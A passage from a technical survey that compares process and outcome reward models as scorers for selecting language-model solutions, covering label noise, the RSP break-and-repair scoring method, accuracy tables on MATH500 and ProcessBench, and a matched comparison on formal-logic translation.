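Label noise is another possible cause. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the scalar PRM's accuracy fell sharply, but the generative PRM's did not. The generative PRM has a different weakness, because it learned mostly from short solutions. Its training set keeps a written check only if every step verdict matches the existing labels, and checks of long solutions seldom pass this filter. Only 28% of the checks passed, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. In engineering, 13.5% passed.

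Attempts to fix these problems helped little. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, step labels from a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the scalar PRM from 65.6% to 66.6%. A looser filter let 45.5% of the generative PRM's checks through and raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 64.8%. The gains would probably have been larger if label errors and lost long solutions were the main causes, although new labels from another language model also contain errors.

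Lee and colleagues turn their results into advice for developers:

| Situation | Suggested scorer |
|---|---|
| Short solutions, clean step labels, little time | Scalar PRM |
| Long solutions or frequent recoveries | Generative ORM, or a scalar ORM if compute is short |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Generative ORM |
| Noisy labels | Either kind of ORM |
| Tight limits on compute or waiting time | Either kind of scalar scorer |
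| Little training data | Either kind of generative scorer |

The last row is based on a test in which each scorer was trained on a single subject. Compared with training on all 14 subjects, the scalar scorers lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative ones lost little or improved.

### Adding outcome labels to a PRM

A developer doesn't have to choose one kind of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (RSP) combines them in a PRM that can represent recoveries. For each step, the scorer estimates a *break* probability b, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability r, that it fixes an earlier error. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new value is

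v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r.

Suppose a solution starts out valid and one step has a break probability of 0.8, so the probability that the solution is valid falls to 0.2. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, that probability rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.75. The minimum rule would score this solution 0.2, and the last-step rule would score it 0.75. Step labels train the intermediate values. Final-answer labels train the last value, but because it depends on all the earlier ones, they also adjust the estimates for earlier steps.

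The test used MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, with six generators and 8 to 128 candidates per problem. The table gives accuracy averaged over all generators and candidate counts. CRM is the step-trained scorer from the beam-search comparison in the previous section, and OVM is the outcome-supervised value model of Yu, Gao and Wang.

| Scorer | Training labels | Average accuracy (%) |
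|---|---|---|
| None (single answer) | None | 64.4 |
| Plain PRM | Steps | 69.1 |
| CRM | Steps | 72.1 |
| CRM | Steps and outcomes | 73.4 |
| OVM | Outcomes | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps, from a larger dataset | 74.1 |
| RSP | Steps | 72.0 |
| RSP | Outcomes | 74.2 |
| RSP | Steps and outcomes | 74.4 |

Adding outcome labels raised CRM by 1.3 points and RSP by 2.4. Adding step labels to an RSP scorer that already had outcome labels raised it by only 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. However, the scorers trained on both kinds of label had three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one, and the step labels covered only a fifth of PRM800K. The outcome labels, from the filtered *AceMath* data, were also cleaner than labels from an answer check alone.

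The plain PRM did worst with solutions from a Qwen3 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought. It chose a correct solution 46.0% of the time, compared with 62.4% for OVM and 51.6% for a single answer with no selection. The PRM would do this badly if it missed when a solution recovered from an earlier mistake, but the experiment did not test for that.

Step labels were much more useful for other tasks. At finding errors on *ProcessBench*, RSP scored 58.3 with step labels alone, 56.2 with outcome labels alone and 65.8 with both. In beam search, it scored 59.7% with step labels alone, 69.5% with outcome labels alone and 72.2% with both.

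### PRMs that work like ORMs

Every PRM in the RSP comparison ranked candidates by its score at the last step. Zhou and colleagues use their Prefix Utility Model in much the same way, treating a complete solution as one long prefix. A PRM used this way takes the whole solution as input and returns one number, as an ORM does. The two then differ only in their training, and the Prefix Utility Model differs little even there, since all its labels come from final answers. Its best-of-N accuracy was the highest or nearly the highest across four generators and three mathematics benchmarks, ahead of a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

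Using only the last step's score can put a conventional PRM at a disadvantage. PRM800K has no labels after the first mistake, so the last step of a wrong solution usually had no training target. The plain PRM's 69.1% might therefore have been higher with the minimum or product of the step scores. In tests by Lee and colleagues, using the last step instead of the minimum lowered the average by 0.9 points. A gain of that size would not close the gap to OVM.

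### Which differences survive a matched comparison

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared an ORM and a PRM built from the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same data and training budget. The task was to judge translations of written problems into formal logic, which is closer to program code than to mathematical prose. A translation can run without errors and give the expected verdict but still state a different problem, for example because it has "less than" where the original has "greater than".

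On 950 translations by language models, the ORM rated a random correct translation above a random incorrect one 76.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the PRM. Across six unfamiliar collections, the PRM averaged about 69% and the ORM 54%, and the PRM did better on five of the six. The errors in those collections were made by deliberately editing correct translations, for example by flipping a comparison. Such errors are confined to one place, which should suit a model that scores each step.

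Singh and colleagues also varied how the scorer rated a translation. Scoring each step and taking the minimum reached 82.7% with outcome labels and 63.3% with step labels. Scoring the whole translation at once reached 92% with an ordinary classifier and 98.3% with a single "Yes" or "No" token. Scoring the whole text mattered more here than the choice between step and outcome labels. These figures measure how well a scorer separates right from wrong translations, and the differences in best-of-N accuracy could be smaller.

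The evidence that step labels improve best-of-N comes mainly from mathematics and largely from one dataset, PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K to train their small scorers, and Lee and colleagues trained their mathematics scorers on the dataset directly. In both cases, the scalar PRM beat a scalar ORM trained on the same solutions. The scalar PRM had no such advantage on MMLU-Pro, where a language model supplied the step labels. The RSP results suggest that the advantage can also disappear in mathematics when outcome labels are plentiful and well filtered.

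The generative ORM also kept its lead on MMLU-Pro when the data matched, but the lead came from having the model write out a check, and the model used far more compute. A developer with a good answer key and no annotators probably loses little by training an ORM to choose among finished answers. Step labels are easier to justify when the system must also locate the error.
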